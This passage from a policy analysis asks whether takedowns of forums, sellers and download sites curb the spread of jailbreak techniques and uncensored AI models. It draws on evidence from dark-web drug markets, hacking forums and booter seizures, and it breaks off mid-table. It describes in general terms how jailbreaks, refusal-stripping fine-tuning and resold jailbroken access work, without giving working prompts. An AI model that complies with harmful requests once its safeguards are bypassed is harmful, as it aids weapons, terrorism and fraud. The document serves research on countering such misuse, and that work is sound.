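# Whether disrupting online forums curbs the spread of jailbreak techniques and uncensored models

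## What is being spread, and what would it mean for a takedown to work?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. People swap jailbreaks on web forums and in chat channels. In some of the same places, sellers advertise paid access to chatbots they have already jailbroken. Other people post altered copies of AI models that no longer refuse, on the same sites where developers publish models for download.

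Police, courts and internet companies have long experience of closing online communities that trade in drugs, stolen data and other illegal goods. They could try the same with the places where jailbreaks and altered models circulate, but it is hard to say whether this would reduce the harm people can do with AI. This is partly because what is being spread varies so much, and partly because people who call a takedown a success can mean at least five different things.

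### The goods

The model behind a chatbot learns from a very large body of text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. In refusal training, the developer later trains the model on requests it should decline until it usually declines them. Much of the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so the right input can sometimes still get the model to reveal it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a website or an app. The provider can watch what they ask, patch a weakness and cut off an abuser. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, contrasts hosted models, which a developer can restrict or withdraw, with downloadable files, which nobody can recall once they are out. Firms fine-tune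 a general model, training it a little more on selected data, to make it good at a narrow job. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal training.

A jailbreak prompt is a piece of text. It costs nothing to copy and needs no infrastructure, but against a hosted model it stops working once the provider patches the weakness it exploits. (Against a copy of an open-weight model on someone's own computer, the same text goes on working, since no provider can reach that copy.)

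A jailbreak seller charges for access to a jailbroken hosted model or an uncensored model. The seller needs servers, a way to take payment and somewhere to find customers. A seller who resells a hosted model in disguise also needs accounts with the company whose rules the service breaks. Other parties control most of these things and can withdraw them.

An uncensored model is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In a test reported in the Combating Terrorism Center's article, two such models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the harmful requests. An uncensored model is a file that keeps working wherever a copy exists. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, found misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

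Having the file does not guarantee having a capable assistant, though. CTC at West Point notes that removing a model's refusals can make it measurably worse at other things, and that the largest open-weight models, with trillions of parameters, are too big for home hardware. CTC treats size as only a logistics problem, because anyone with enough computing power could run such a model and sell access to it. That person would then depend on servers and payments, like any other jailbreak seller.

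### What a takedown removes

A takedown is any action that closes a site, forum, channel or account, and the various kinds remove quite different things.

- **Seizure.** Police, usually with a court order, take over a site's domain name, its servers or both. Taking the domain removes an address. Taking the servers also removes the archive of posts and the record of who has dealt honestly with whom, and it may give investigators the user list. Members keep whatever they had already copied.
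- **Arrest.** This removes a person, along with that person's skills and passwords. The site may carry on under someone else.
- **Platform ban.** A company such as a social network closes a group or an account on its own service. The community loses its audience and the ease with which newcomers found it, but its members remain at liberty and usually online. When a platform or service provider withdraws service from a community or a person in this way, the usual word is deplatforming.
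- **Withdrawal of hosting or payment.** A hosting company removes the computers a site runs on, and the site is down until it finds another host. A payment company removes income. That can ruin a seller and does nothing at all to people who share prompts for free.

*How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) describes the persistent limits of site takedowns and arrests for cybercrime in general: sites re-form under new names, the important people stay anonymous, and many of them live in countries where police cooperation is weak.

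Jailbreak sellers probably have the most to lose from nearly all of these actions. People who swap prompts would lose a meeting place and perhaps an archive. A takedown of an uncensored model would remove one download address but not the existing copies.

### Displacement and its opposite

The standard objection to any takedown is that people will go somewhere else. Criminologists use the term "displacement" when an activity moves to another place, time, method or seller after a takedown. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, lists five forms of displacement, and each has a plausible counterpart in the spread of jailbreak techniques and uncensored models.

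| Form of displacement | What changes | What it could look like with AI goods |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | the place | A forum's members regroup in a private chat channel |
| Temporal | the time | A seller shuts for a month after a police raid, then reopens |
| Target | the target | Users give up on one company's chatbot and work on another's |
| Tactical | the method | Users stop trying prompts and download an uncensored model |
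| Offence | the crime | A seller of jailbroken access turns to selling stolen passwords |

Guerette distinguishes displacement from replacement, in which a new offender takes over from one the police have arrested. This difference hardly matters to a buyer, so for AI goods it is more useful to count a change of seller as displacement too.

Guerette calls displacement benign when the displaced activity does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. The tactical displacement in the table could well be malign. When someone tries jailbreak prompts on a hosted model, the provider can notice and close the account. If a takedown pushes that person to an uncensored model on a private machine, the number of forum posts falls, but it also becomes harder for anyone to see what the person does next.

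Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement, a fall in activity beyond the place targeted. Guerette gives two mechanisms for it, deterrence and discouragement. People are deterred when they hear of the action, are unsure how far it reaches and overestimate their own risk. They are discouraged when the activity comes to seem more effort than it is worth.

Research on ordinary crime mostly doesn't support the objection that offenders "will just move". Guerette cites a review, carried out with Kate Bowers, of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. The evaluators saw displacement in 26 percent of 572 separate checks and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. The review excluded projects built around targeted police tactics, which are the offline measures most similar to a forum seizure, but research on policing has similar findings. In *Problem‐oriented policing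 for reducing crime and disorder*, Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) found that projects aimed at particular places were more likely to spread benefits to adjacent areas than to push crime into them.

Criminologists attribute the lack of displacement offline largely to the difficulty of moving. An offender does not know the next neighbourhood, travel takes effort, and other dealers may already hold the territory. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) argues that moving takes cybercriminals almost no effort by comparison. For example, the operator of a blacklisted spam server can change its address and carry on. This is a reason to expect more displacement after an online takedown than after a street-level one, but the argument is based on how the internet works, not on measurements. Ife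 and colleagues also point out that internet users become familiar with particular sites and services, much as people do with parts of a city, so some of the difficulty remains.

The effect of a takedown also depends on members' motives. According to Guerette, career offenders and people motivated by money tend to look for a new opportunity, while opportunists tend to stop. A seller with a monthly income at stake has a strong reason to reopen, whereas a curious teenager who came across jailbreak prompts on a popular site may never look for another. A community could therefore lose most of its members after a takedown but keep nearly all of its determined misusers, in which case a headcount would overstate the takedown's success.

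Resilience is how fully and how fast a market or community recovers its former activity after a takedown. A fast recovery is not always a full one. One forum may regain half its old traffic within a week and stay at that level, while another takes a year to recover completely.

### Five things "it worked" can mean

The possible results of a takedown form a sequence, from the easiest to measure to the one that matters most.

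1. **Activity at the closed site.** Posts, members or sales at the place that the takedown hit.
2. **Activity across all sites.** The same count, with every place where people might have gone added in.
3. **Availability of the good.** Whether someone who wants a working jailbreak, a seller's service or an uncensored model can still get it, and at what cost in money and time.
4. **Misuse capability.** What a person with given skill, money and time can get AI to do for a harmful end.
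5. **Harm.** Frauds, attacks, abuse and other injuries that actually happen.

A takedown can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Activity on the closed site may fall while activity across all sites does not, because users move elsewhere. Even if total activity falls, the material can remain easy to get because people have copied it. For example, if talk about uncensored models fell by 80 percent everywhere but the files stayed up in two or three places that a search engine can find, a newcomer would get one about as easily as before. Activity can also rise when a technique stops working, as when a provider patches a popular jailbreak and the forum is busier than ever with people complaining about it.

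Making jailbreaks harder to find does not necessarily reduce what people can do, because they can use substitutes. A person who cannot find a jailbreak for one model may do just as well with another model that needs none. In a pilot study that CTC at West Point published, testers asked 27 models for help with terrorism, using no jailbreaks and asking each question once. Around a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The figure does not describe the leading hosted chatbots, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, including two deliberately stripped of refusals. But it does mean that someone who can choose freely among models may lose little capability when they lose access to jailbreaks.

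Finally, harm requires a person with a motive, and usually materials, money and nerve as well. It is also slow to appear in records. The article calls arrests and prosecutions that mention an AI model a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that reached a charge. Serious attacks are also so rare that a year without one proves little about whether a takedown worked.

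An experiment by Gallo and colleagues shows that different measures of the same intervention can give very different results. In it, 392 online participants traded for 20 rounds in artificial markets, each with three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could lie about what they were selling, as they can on a criminal marketplace. In one version, each purchase had a 20 percent chance of never arriving, and the buyer did not learn that outside interference was the cause. This imitates, for example, a bank canceling stolen cards just after a criminal has bought them.

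Over the last ten rounds, participants sold 18 percent fewer goods than in undisturbed markets. Market efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that participants realised, was 70 percent lower, and sellers' earnings were 63 percent lower. Buyers' earnings did not change. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether one measures sales, sellers' income or buyers' outcomes. The participants were volunteers playing for points, so the percentages should not be applied to real sellers of jailbroken AI. But the choice of measure still matters, because misuse depends on what buyers are able to do, while most of what police and researchers can count after a takedown concerns sellers and sites.

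### Measuring displacement

The step from the closed site to all sites has a standard statistic. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, devised the weighted displacement quotient for studies of burglary. It needs counts from three areas, before and after the intervention:

**WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)**

Here A is the target, B is wherever the activity may move, and C is a control that the intervention should not affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) uses this notation, and Guerette gives the same formula with other letters. The denominator measures success at the target and the numerator measures the change in the places nearby, both relative to the control.

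Take an invented case. Police close a forum's main section, and researchers count posts about jailbreaks per month.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, the target forum | 1,000 | 400 |
| B, rival forums | 500 | 700 |
| C, unrelated technology forums | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The numerator is 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the quotient is −0.33. This means that increases elsewhere offset a third of the reduction at the target. In raw numbers, posts fell by 600 at the target and rose by 200 at its rivals, for a net fall of 400.

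A negative quotient points to displacement and a positive one to diffusion of benefits. Between 0 and −1, the takedown still achieved something on balance. Below −1, the rivals gained more than the target lost. Above +1, activity fell more in the surrounding places than at the target itself. All of this presumes that activity at the target really did fall against the control, since a rise there would flip the signs. (The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Guerette's guide works through a policing project in Lancashire and reports a quotient of 0.411, but the counts printed beside it give about 0.26. Either value means that nearby streets benefited too.)

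Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, applied the quotient to a set of British burglary-prevention schemes and concluded that, where burglary fell, the surrounding area was more likely to benefit than to be harmed. Cahill applied it to rebuilt public housing in Milwaukee, where the results were mixed, and in Washington, where benefits consistently spread. Her displacement areas were rings around each site, one reaching out to 1,000 feet and the next to 2,000. A forum has no physical surroundings, so anyone studying a takedown has to choose B by other means, such as shared usernames, links between sites or a shared topic, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

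If, in the example, another 400 posts a month had gone to private channels that the researchers could not see, the true quotient would be −1, and the takedown would only have moved people elsewhere. Guerette warns that displacement can be undetectable when offenders move somewhere that yields no data, which must be common for online communities. Choosing a B that is too large causes a different error, because 200 extra posts are hard to detect on a site that carries 100,000.

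The control matters just as much. If the figures for A and B are the same as before, but C grows from 10,000 to 14,000 because interest in the whole subject is rising, the rivals' growth from 500 to 700 only keeps pace and the quotient is 0. The 200 extra posts that previously counted as displacement now count as background growth. This is why Cahill insists that the quotient is descriptive. It can show that displacement may have occurred, but it doesn't settle its absolute size.

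Small numbers bring a further problem. If the target had slipped only from 1,000 posts to 990 while the rivals drifted up from 500 to 520, the quotient would be −2, an alarming figure that rests on almost nothing. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, trace this volatility to the division, since a bottom line close to zero can send the result anywhere. They propose adding and subtracting changes instead:

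**WDD = (change in A − change in A's control) + (change in B − change in B's control)**

This version needs a separate control for B, but it comes with a standard error, the typical size of the swings that chance alone would produce. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts. With flat controls of 1,000 and 500 posts, the invented takedown scores −400 with a standard error of about 75, far outside the range of chance. That calculation treats posts as independent events, but posts come in threads and quarrels, so the real uncertainty would be larger. Wheeler and Ratcliffe also show that it is hard to learn much from rare events. With about five incidents in each area, a statistically convincing result would need a drop of more than twelve. A study of jailbreak sellers would have the same problem, because only a handful may be active at a time.

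### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Bowers and Johnson designed the quotient for cases where, as Cahill explains, researchers lack long runs of data. For online communities, researchers often have long runs of daily or weekly counts, and two other methods make better use of them.

An interrupted time series takes the trend before the takedown, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. In its simplest form the analyst fits

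**Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D**

where Y is activity in week t, T is the week of the takedown, and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The coefficient b2 is the immediate jump, and b3 is the change in slope afterwards. A market that collapses and then recovers has a large negative b2 and a positive b3, so the method captures resilience as well as the initial shock. Its weakness is that it credits the takedown with anything else that happened at the same moment. With AI goods that is a serious matter, because a new model release or a patch from a provider can change the traffic on a jailbreak forum overnight.

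Synthetic control accounts for shared shocks by comparing the closed community with a weighted average of similar communities that the takedown did not touch. The analyst chooses the weights, perhaps 50 percent for one forum, 30 percent for another and 20 percent for a third, so that the average matches the closed community's history before the takedown as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the takedown. To judge whether that gap could be chance, the analyst repeats the exercise for each untouched community as if it had been the one closed, and checks whether the real gap is unusually large by comparison.

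This method has a flaw when applied to takedowns, because the forums most like the closed one are also where its members are most likely to go. If activity at the target falls by 600 posts a month and displaced members add 100 to the blend, the estimated fall will be 700, which makes the takedown look more effective than it was. Researchers can leave the likely destinations out of the pool and count activity there separately, but the blend will then be a worse match for the target.

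## What happened after police closed drug markets and hacking forums?

Researchers' best evidence on the effects of takedowns comes from drug markets on the dark web, which are shopping sites that people reach through anonymity software. Sellers use pseudonyms and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. Most buyers leave reviews, so researchers can estimate sales by copying the pages every week. Bitcoin payments are recorded in a public ledger, which lets analysts follow customers from a closed market to the next one. Hacking forums are more like the places where jailbreaks circulate, but they leave much poorer records.

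### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Silk Road, the first successful market of this type, opened in February 2011. The FBI shut it in October 2013, arrested its founder and seized bitcoin worth more than $33 million. Customers could move to rival markets. In the six weeks after the closure, the number of dealers doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep, according to counts cited in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017). Former Silk Road moderators opened Silk Road 2 about a month after the shutdown.

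Those counts cover only the rivals. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin used customer reviews to estimate total sales across all the large markets. By late January 2014, the total was well above its level before the raid. They concluded that the Silk Road takedown had produced many competing markets instead of ending this kind of trade.

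The next big police action, Operation Onymous, hit several markets at once on November 5, 2014. Agencies from 16 European countries and the United States took part, and the operation led to 17 arrests. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied five of the largest markets of the time. Police had seized three of them (Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra) and left Agora and Evolution alone. The study's data on prices, listings, active dealers and reviews came from an independent researcher's copies of the markets' pages, which covered 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it.

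Sales fell for about nine weeks, both overall and on Agora and Evolution, the two markets the police had not touched. They then recovered, and two months after the operation they were about twice as high as before it. Prices barely changed. The number of active dealers fell and then climbed back almost to its October peak, although only two of the five markets were still open. New dealers joined Agora and Evolution at a lower rate until the start of 2015. The early dip on these two markets is a diffusion of benefits, but it wore off within a couple of months.

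Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also tracked individual dealers by name, to see which of them were selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

| Where the dealer sold before Onymous | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

The top row may partly reflect deterrence, but the matching could only identify dealers who kept the same name or a very similar one, so anyone who reopened under a new name counts as having quit. Dealers may also have moved to a smaller market or gone back to selling in person. Sales doubled on the two surviving markets, so dealers were clearly still supplying customers.

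The doubling needs some care too. The markets had been growing fast before the raid, and Décary-Hétu and Giommoni say they cannot separate its effect from that growth. Sales might have risen even further without it. The page copies were also too patchy for an interrupted time series. Soska and Christin's estimate, in dollars, had the total back above half its former level within weeks of Onymous, which is a recovery but a less dramatic one. (The two results need not conflict, since Soska and Christin treated their data from February 2015 onwards as unreliable.)

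A later study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, was able to use an interrupted time series, with almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. It estimates that the markets immediately lost 627 vendors after Onymous, the biggest police operation up to that time. They lost more, 910 vendors, when Evolution, a very large market, closed in March 2015. Police played no part in that closure, which was an exit scam in which Evolution's administrators disappeared with their customers' money.

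### Twenty-four closures

In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) studied 24 dark web market closures between 2013 and 2019, using data on 133 million Bitcoin transactions among 38 million users. Twelve were exit scams, nine were police raids, and three were voluntary shutdowns by the administrators. After a closure, total trade across the remaining markets dipped, then recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three.

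Those figures probably make the markets look more resilient than they were. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) dates each recovery with an indicator that stock traders use, which compares a shorter running average of trade with a longer one. It shows when the trend turned upwards, but there is no control series to show what trade would have been without the closure. The average recovery time also gives every market equal weight. According to the preprint's table, AlphaBay handled over $1.1 billion in its lifetime, while House of Lions, which police also raided, handled about $1,700. Closing House of Lions should not have visibly reduced total trade for even a day. The nine-week dip after Onymous is a better guide to what happens when police close several substantial markets at once.

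ElBahrawy and colleagues counted people as migrants if they started trading on another open market after their own closed. The median migrant had traded about $3,900 in total, and the median non-migrant about $390. Around 38 percent of all users in the data had made only one transaction. A headcount would have overstated the damage from a closure, because the people who stopped trading were mostly those who had traded little, while the heavy traders continued elsewhere.

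The researchers measured how many regulars stayed by counting "returning users", people active on a given day who had also been active in the week before. In the median case, the count five days after a closure was 85% of the count on the day of the closure.

### Why the trade comes back

After a market closes, trade first recovers on rivals that are still open. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, users had at least two existing markets to choose from after every closure but one, so trade could resume without anyone building a new market. On average, 66 percent of the users who moved went to the same market, usually one of the largest. Buyers and sellers each want to be where the other is, and the largest surviving market is the obvious guess for both. The top destination's share of all trade more than doubled, to 27 percent, within about six days.

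A seller who moves to another market needs buyers' trust. Nobody there can sue or call the police, so a seller's main asset is a record of satisfied customers. Sellers can carry some of this reputation with them by registering the same name and proving they are the same person with a PGP key, an encryption key that only its owner can use to sign messages. Other websites helped with this for years. One search engine, Grams, let buyers look up a seller's name or key and see reviews from several markets together.

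Buyers can also keep dealing with a seller directly after a market closes. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, examined direct Bitcoin payments between people who used the same markets. They found about 138,000 pairs who paid each other persistently, with payments totalling $1.5 billion. When a market closed, casual pairs stopped trading almost immediately, while trade between persistent pairs declined only slowly. Across 33 closures, persistent pairs traded a tenth as much as casual pairs beforehand, but more than them within a few weeks. The Bitcoin ledger does not show what a payment was for, so some of these may not have been drug deals. But about 37,000 people seem to have met a persistent partner through a market, and they could still trade with that partner after it closed.

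Police raids also publicize drug markets, and the evidence on whether this attracts customers is mixed. News of a raid can teach millions of people that a market exists and that drugs can be bought online. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites work by the sociologist Isak Ladegaard that links press coverage of the two Silk Road takedowns to higher sales afterwards. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni looked for the same effect after Onymous and found none among dealers, who signed up more slowly. Sales rose later, but the researchers could not tell whether the news had drawn new customers or the growth was already under way. If publicity does attract customers, the effect is probably delayed, because newcomers first have to learn how to use the software and buy bitcoin.

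### Did Operation Bayonet do more damage?

In 2017 police tried to break this cycle by closing one market while secretly running another. On July 5 the FBI and its partners took down AlphaBay, then the largest market, and had its administrator arrested in Thailand, but they did not announce it. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) recounts that users first suspected an exit scam. Many of them moved to Hansa, a market that Dutch police had already taken over. The police had altered Hansa's code to collect more information and switched off the encryption of private messages, so they could read buyers' postal addresses. They closed Hansa on July 20, after 27 days in control, and announced the operation.

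There are good reasons to expect this operation to hurt more than a plain seizure. Users who moved to Hansa, as users usually move to another market after a closure, were on a site the police controlled. A seller who had used Hansa could not know what the police had recorded, and keeping the same name and PGP key, normally a seller's main asset, might now link the next shop to an investigation. Customers also had to worry that any market they tried next might be a trap. *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017), the official announcement, presented the strategy as a way to magnify the disruption. It describes what the police intended, since it came out on the day Hansa closed, too early for anyone to have measured an effect.

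Van Wegberg and Verburgh studied all 220 vendors who joined the forum of Dream Market, the largest surviving market, in July and August 2017. They used the dark web search engine Grams to find out where each had sold before. Half came from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The researchers found no history for the remaining 40 percent. Among the 131 vendors with a known past, two thirds had changed neither their name nor their encryption key. The number of vendors from AlphaBay rose sharply right after that market closed and then levelled off, while the number with no history kept rising after Hansa closed. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of the vendors with no history were established sellers who had abandoned their reputations and started again.

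Van Wegberg and Verburgh's study is well conceived, but its result is weaker than the label "game-changing" suggests. Genuine beginners also join a market that has just become the largest, and without knowing the usual share of unknown names among new vendors, we can't tell whether 40 percent is high. The near-absence of Hansa sellers is also weak evidence, because Hansa's lifetime trade was only about 11 percent of AlphaBay's. If its sellers had moved to Dream Market in proportion, about 12 would have turned up, but only about four did. Another 18 or so who had sold on both Hansa and AlphaBay still moved. Van Wegberg and Verburgh note that they observed a short window and might have seen only the first effects.

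The strongest support comes from a longer series. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2024) used payments between 2011 and 2021 to sort users of 31 markets into buyers and sellers. After Bayonet, the number of buyers dropped but quickly recovered, while the number of sellers fell further. The number of sellers active on more than one market at a time, who typically earned the most, fell by 99 percent by the end of March 2018 and stayed low through 2021. An earlier version, *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023), also mapped direct payments between sellers, a rough stand-in for the wholesale supply chain. That network shrank in 2017 and 2018, then regrew in 2019 and 2020 more slowly than the network of buyers.

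This change lasted much longer than the one after Onymous, though Bayonet may not have caused all of it. ElBahrawy and colleagues' table lists two more market closures in the following three months: a raid on the Russian Anonymous Marketplace by Russian police or their partners in September, and an exit scam by TradeRoute's operators in October. Trade then gathered on a Russian-language market called Hydra (a different site from the one seized in 2014), which eventually held over 80 percent of market revenue. Sellers have less reason to use several sites when one site has nearly all the customers. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale when AlphaBay became dominant and the share of multi-market sellers fell from 20 to 10 percent. The data also cover only Bitcoin, so a seller whom Bayonet had frightened into using a harder-to-trace currency would drop out of the count.

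No one can separate the effects of Hansa's infiltration from those of AlphaBay's closure, because they came 15 days apart. The loss of AlphaBay, the biggest market, might have caused most of the damage by itself. Operation Bayonet most likely hurt well-connected sellers for years but hardly reduced buyers' access. On the scale from activity at one site to real harm, that would make it a success at the lower levels and close to a failure at the level of availability.

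Police have continued to close markets. In June 2025 European agencies seized Archetyp, which had over half a million active users and more than 17,000 listings according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. These figures show how big the market was, but measuring the effect of its closure takes months of data from other markets.

### Hacking forums

Members of hacking forums buy and sell things, but much of a forum's value comes from members teaching each other methods, giving away tools, making friends and finding partners. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a paper on booter seizures, describes Hack Forums, long the most popular of these sites, as a social space as much as a marketplace, and notes that most of its users are not provably involved in any crime. When a forum closes, its members keep the knowledge and contacts they gained there.

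Piracy provides the closest thing to a measured precedent for jailbreaks and uncensored models. Pirated files resemble them more than drugs do, because a single copy can supply everybody. In a 2014 study that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni summarise, Décary-Hétu tested how several large international police operations affected the groups that release pirated films, games and software. An interrupted time series analysis showed no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

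The evidence on the best-known hacking forums is weaker, consisting only of police announcements and reports from journalists and security companies. The longest chain of closures began with RaidForums, a site for trading stolen databases. US and European authorities announced its seizure in April 2022, some weeks after it had gone offline and its founder had been arrested in Britain. By then a regular member, Conor Fitzpatrick, had opened BreachForums as a replacement. US police arrested Fitzpatrick in March 2023. Another administrator kept the site running for a few days, then closed it for fear that investigators had got into its systems. A new BreachForums opened that June. The FBI seized it in May 2024, and it was back within about two weeks.

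Later versions of BreachForums were less stable. The forum went offline in April 2025, and French police arrested several suspected operators that June. A revival that summer lasted only weeks before people associated with it warned that the police controlled it. In October the FBI and French authorities seized another BreachForums domain, which was by then being used to extort companies whose data had been stolen. The name was still in use in January 2026, when a leak exposed about 324,000 accounts from the forum's user table. After almost four years of arrests and seizures, stolen-data traders still had some version of BreachForums, but members had to wonder who ran it and who had a copy of the membership list.

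Cracked and Nulled were much larger and less exclusive. Police led by Germany seized both in January 2025, and Europol put their combined membership at more than 10 million. That figure counts registered accounts, many of them presumably idle or duplicates, and doesn't show where active members went. Europol also said the forums offered AI-based tools for finding security weaknesses, so there was some actual overlap with AI misuse. Security companies reported that Cracked was back at a new address within months. There is no comparably clear report that Nulled returned.

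XSS was a Russian-language forum for more serious criminals, with about 50,000 registered users. In July 2025 police in Kyiv arrested its suspected administrator, who according to Europol had made more than €7 million from advertising and from fees for settling members' disputes. Police also seized the forum's main address. XSS reappeared elsewhere within days, but journalists and security analysts say members trusted it less than before. Many suspected a trap, and some former moderators set up a competing forum. A count of deals before and after the seizure would be a better test of whether trust fell, but no one has published one. There are also no figures for 2026 to show whether the suspicion lasted.

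These accounts fit the Bayonet theory fairly well. The seizure of BreachForums alone set it back two weeks, while the arrests and rumours of police control seem to have done more to drive its members apart. But the accounts are the impressions of professional forum watchers, and members complain about police traps after every takedown, including those that trade survives easily. Even a real loss of trust at XSS would mostly affect deals between strangers, since members don't need to trust anyone to read a tutorial.

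### What jailbreak communities have in common with these markets

People who share jailbreaks also use pseudonyms, and they can move even more easily than drug market users. A drug market needs software that holds money and resists attack, while a chat channel takes a few minutes to set up, and an invitation link can bring over most of the active members in a day. Members also have many other places to go, since general hacking forums and social media carry this material too. This suggests that jailbreak communities would recover from a shutdown at least as fast as the drug markets did.

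Reputation matters more for paid jailbreak services than for free prompts. Someone who pays for jailbroken access risks being cheated and has no one to complain to, so they look for a seller with a history. That seller has something to lose when police make it dangerous to keep using an old name. Anyone can paste a free prompt into a chatbot and find out within a minute whether it works, so undermining trust in the person who posted it would do little to curb its spread.

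Drugs also have to be sent by post, and Hansa was so valuable to Dutch police because it gave them buyers' addresses. Someone who copies a prompt gives no address and often doesn't have to register. Drug buyers also run out and have to come back, so a nine-week dip in sales can mean weeks without supply, whereas someone who has saved an uncensored model doesn't need to download it again. People who use prompts against hosted models are somewhere in between. They need a new prompt after each patch, so a closure would hurt them most right after one.

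Most of these communities hold no money in escrow, whereas a drug market keeps a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Their members therefore lose no savings when a forum shuts, and nobody can drive them away with an exit scam like Evolution's. The sums are also smaller in general. On the drug markets, 5 percent of sellers took 81 percent of the money, according to Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues, so police had a short list of people worth arresting, and those people had a strong reason to rebuild. Where members share for fun or status, police may have no such list, but fewer people may be willing to start again. This weaker motive to rebuild is the one difference that favours takedowns, and the drug-market data cannot show how large it is.

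Without payments, researchers also lack the ledger that made the drug-market research possible. After a jailbreak forum closed, they would have to match usernames and posts across whatever sites they could see, as Décary-Hétu and Giommoni did with dealers. A member who picked a new name would again look like one who had quit.

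## Why do seizures of attack-for-hire sites wear off, and does attacking trust last longer?

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline with unwanted traffic. Customers need no technical skill. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a December 2022 post by Cambridge security researchers, gives a typical price of about $20 for a month of ten-minute attacks, each strong enough to cut off a home internet connection or a school. Like booters, jailbreak sellers offer cheap access to people who couldn't do the work themselves, and some resell other people's capacity, as small booters do when they pass orders to larger ones. Booters are probably the closest precedent among the illegal online services that researchers have measured well.

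Researchers can measure the harm from booters directly, whereas on drug markets they count sales. Many booter attacks work by reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured machines, forging the victim's address as the sender's, and those machines send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys, called honeypots, that look like such machines. When a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim and the time.

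### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, US authorities seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Anh Vu and colleagues, is the fullest study of the two waves. Some of the researchers had helped the police identify the largest booters beforehand by testing and ranking them every week.

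The researchers hosted the warning page shown to visitors to the seized domains and logged 20.7 million requests to it by the end of July 2023. For visits before the seizures and to replacement sites, they used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, which matched their own log fairly closely (a correlation of 0.81). They took attack counts from two networks of honeypots, Hopscotch and AmpPot, and from alerts collected by Netscout, a network security company. They also recorded the running attack totals that most booters display to impress customers, visiting 207 booters every Monday for two years.

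Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of their address. All 11 booters hit in May came back, with a median delay of 42 hours. The two return rates are not directly comparable, because nine of the 11 had already returned once, so the May list consisted mostly of operators who had shown they would not quit. These nine had also become quicker. They typically had a site running an hour after registering its new domain, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned in December.

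Most customers did not follow the booters to their new domains. The domains seized in December had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while the replacements settled at about 5,000. The researchers put the loss at 80 to 90 percent, slightly more than these round numbers imply. The comparison overstates how much traffic a typical returning booter lost, because the figure from before the seizures covers all 48 booters and the later one covers only the 25 that returned. If those 25 had previously drawn half the traffic, they lost 50 to 60 percent of it.

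Attacks fell much less, and only briefly. The researchers put the drop after the first wave at 20 to 40 percent, using a regression that allows for the underlying trend and the time of year. The coefficients are logarithms, so Hopscotch's −0.499 means that attacks ran at e^−0.499, or 61 percent, of the expected level. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks, before and after | Change after the December 2022 seizures | Change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
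|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (could be chance) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (could be chance) |

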